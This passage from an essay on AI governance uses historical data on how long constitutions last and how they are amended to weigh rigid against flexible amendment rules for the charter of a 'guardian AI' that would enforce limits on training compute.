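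Scher and colleagues think a halt could have to last for decades. They argue that nobody can predict at what scale of training a model becomes dangerous, so limits should err on the side of caution. Before lifting the limits, they would look for years of success in solving safety problems and established agreement among experts that the methods work. A government facing an election or a rival's advances may be tempted to accept weaker evidence, and a high threshold for amendments makes it harder to lift the limits on that basis.

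The best evidence on the other side comes from national constitutions, which also have to restrain powerful people over long periods. Elkins and colleagues traced 792 of them from 1789 to 2006. Half ended within 18 years, and only 19% lasted 50. The researchers measured how easy each constitution was to amend by estimating how much its formal procedure affected the chance of an amendment in a given year, holding other conditions constant. After accounting for wars, coups, changes of regime and other risks, they found that an easily amended constitution had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was hard to amend.

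The researchers argue that rulers who cannot amend a constitution replace it. Norway's constitution had lasted 200 years by 2014, and Ginsburg and Melton mainly credit its flexibility, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Similarly, governments that could not amend a guardian's mandate might try to disable the system or build a rival to it.

The gap between 70% and 13% may not be due to the rule alone. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton themselves found that the formal rule predicts constitutional change less well than a country's "amendment culture", its habit of amending or not amending its constitution. A new global authority would have no such habit to rely on.

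A constitution can also survive while losing its limits. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended so they could run again. Those constitutions count as successes in the data because they survived, but their limits on presidents did not. Mexico's ban on a second term has held since 1917, which the researchers attribute to the constitution's great legitimacy. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. A guardian AI's mandate could likewise be discarded if it is rigid, or lose its limits through amendment if it is flexible.

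A charter might reduce both risks by making it easier to tighten the mandate than to loosen it. The Montreal Protocol's original voting rules somewhat favored tightening. But a change that tightens the limits on developers can loosen the limits on the guardian AI that enforces them. A lower compute cap, for example, lets the guardian watch and stop more people. If every such change passed easily, the guardian's power would grow each time more efficient training led to a lower cap.

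The charter could set an easy procedure for lowering the cap and a hard one for giving the guardian new means of surveillance or force. This would work as long as inspectors could enforce the cap by watching large data centres. Once a few chips were enough to train a dangerous model, lowering the cap would achieve little without new surveillance powers, and the parties would have to decide whether they feared dangerous models more than a guardian with those powers.
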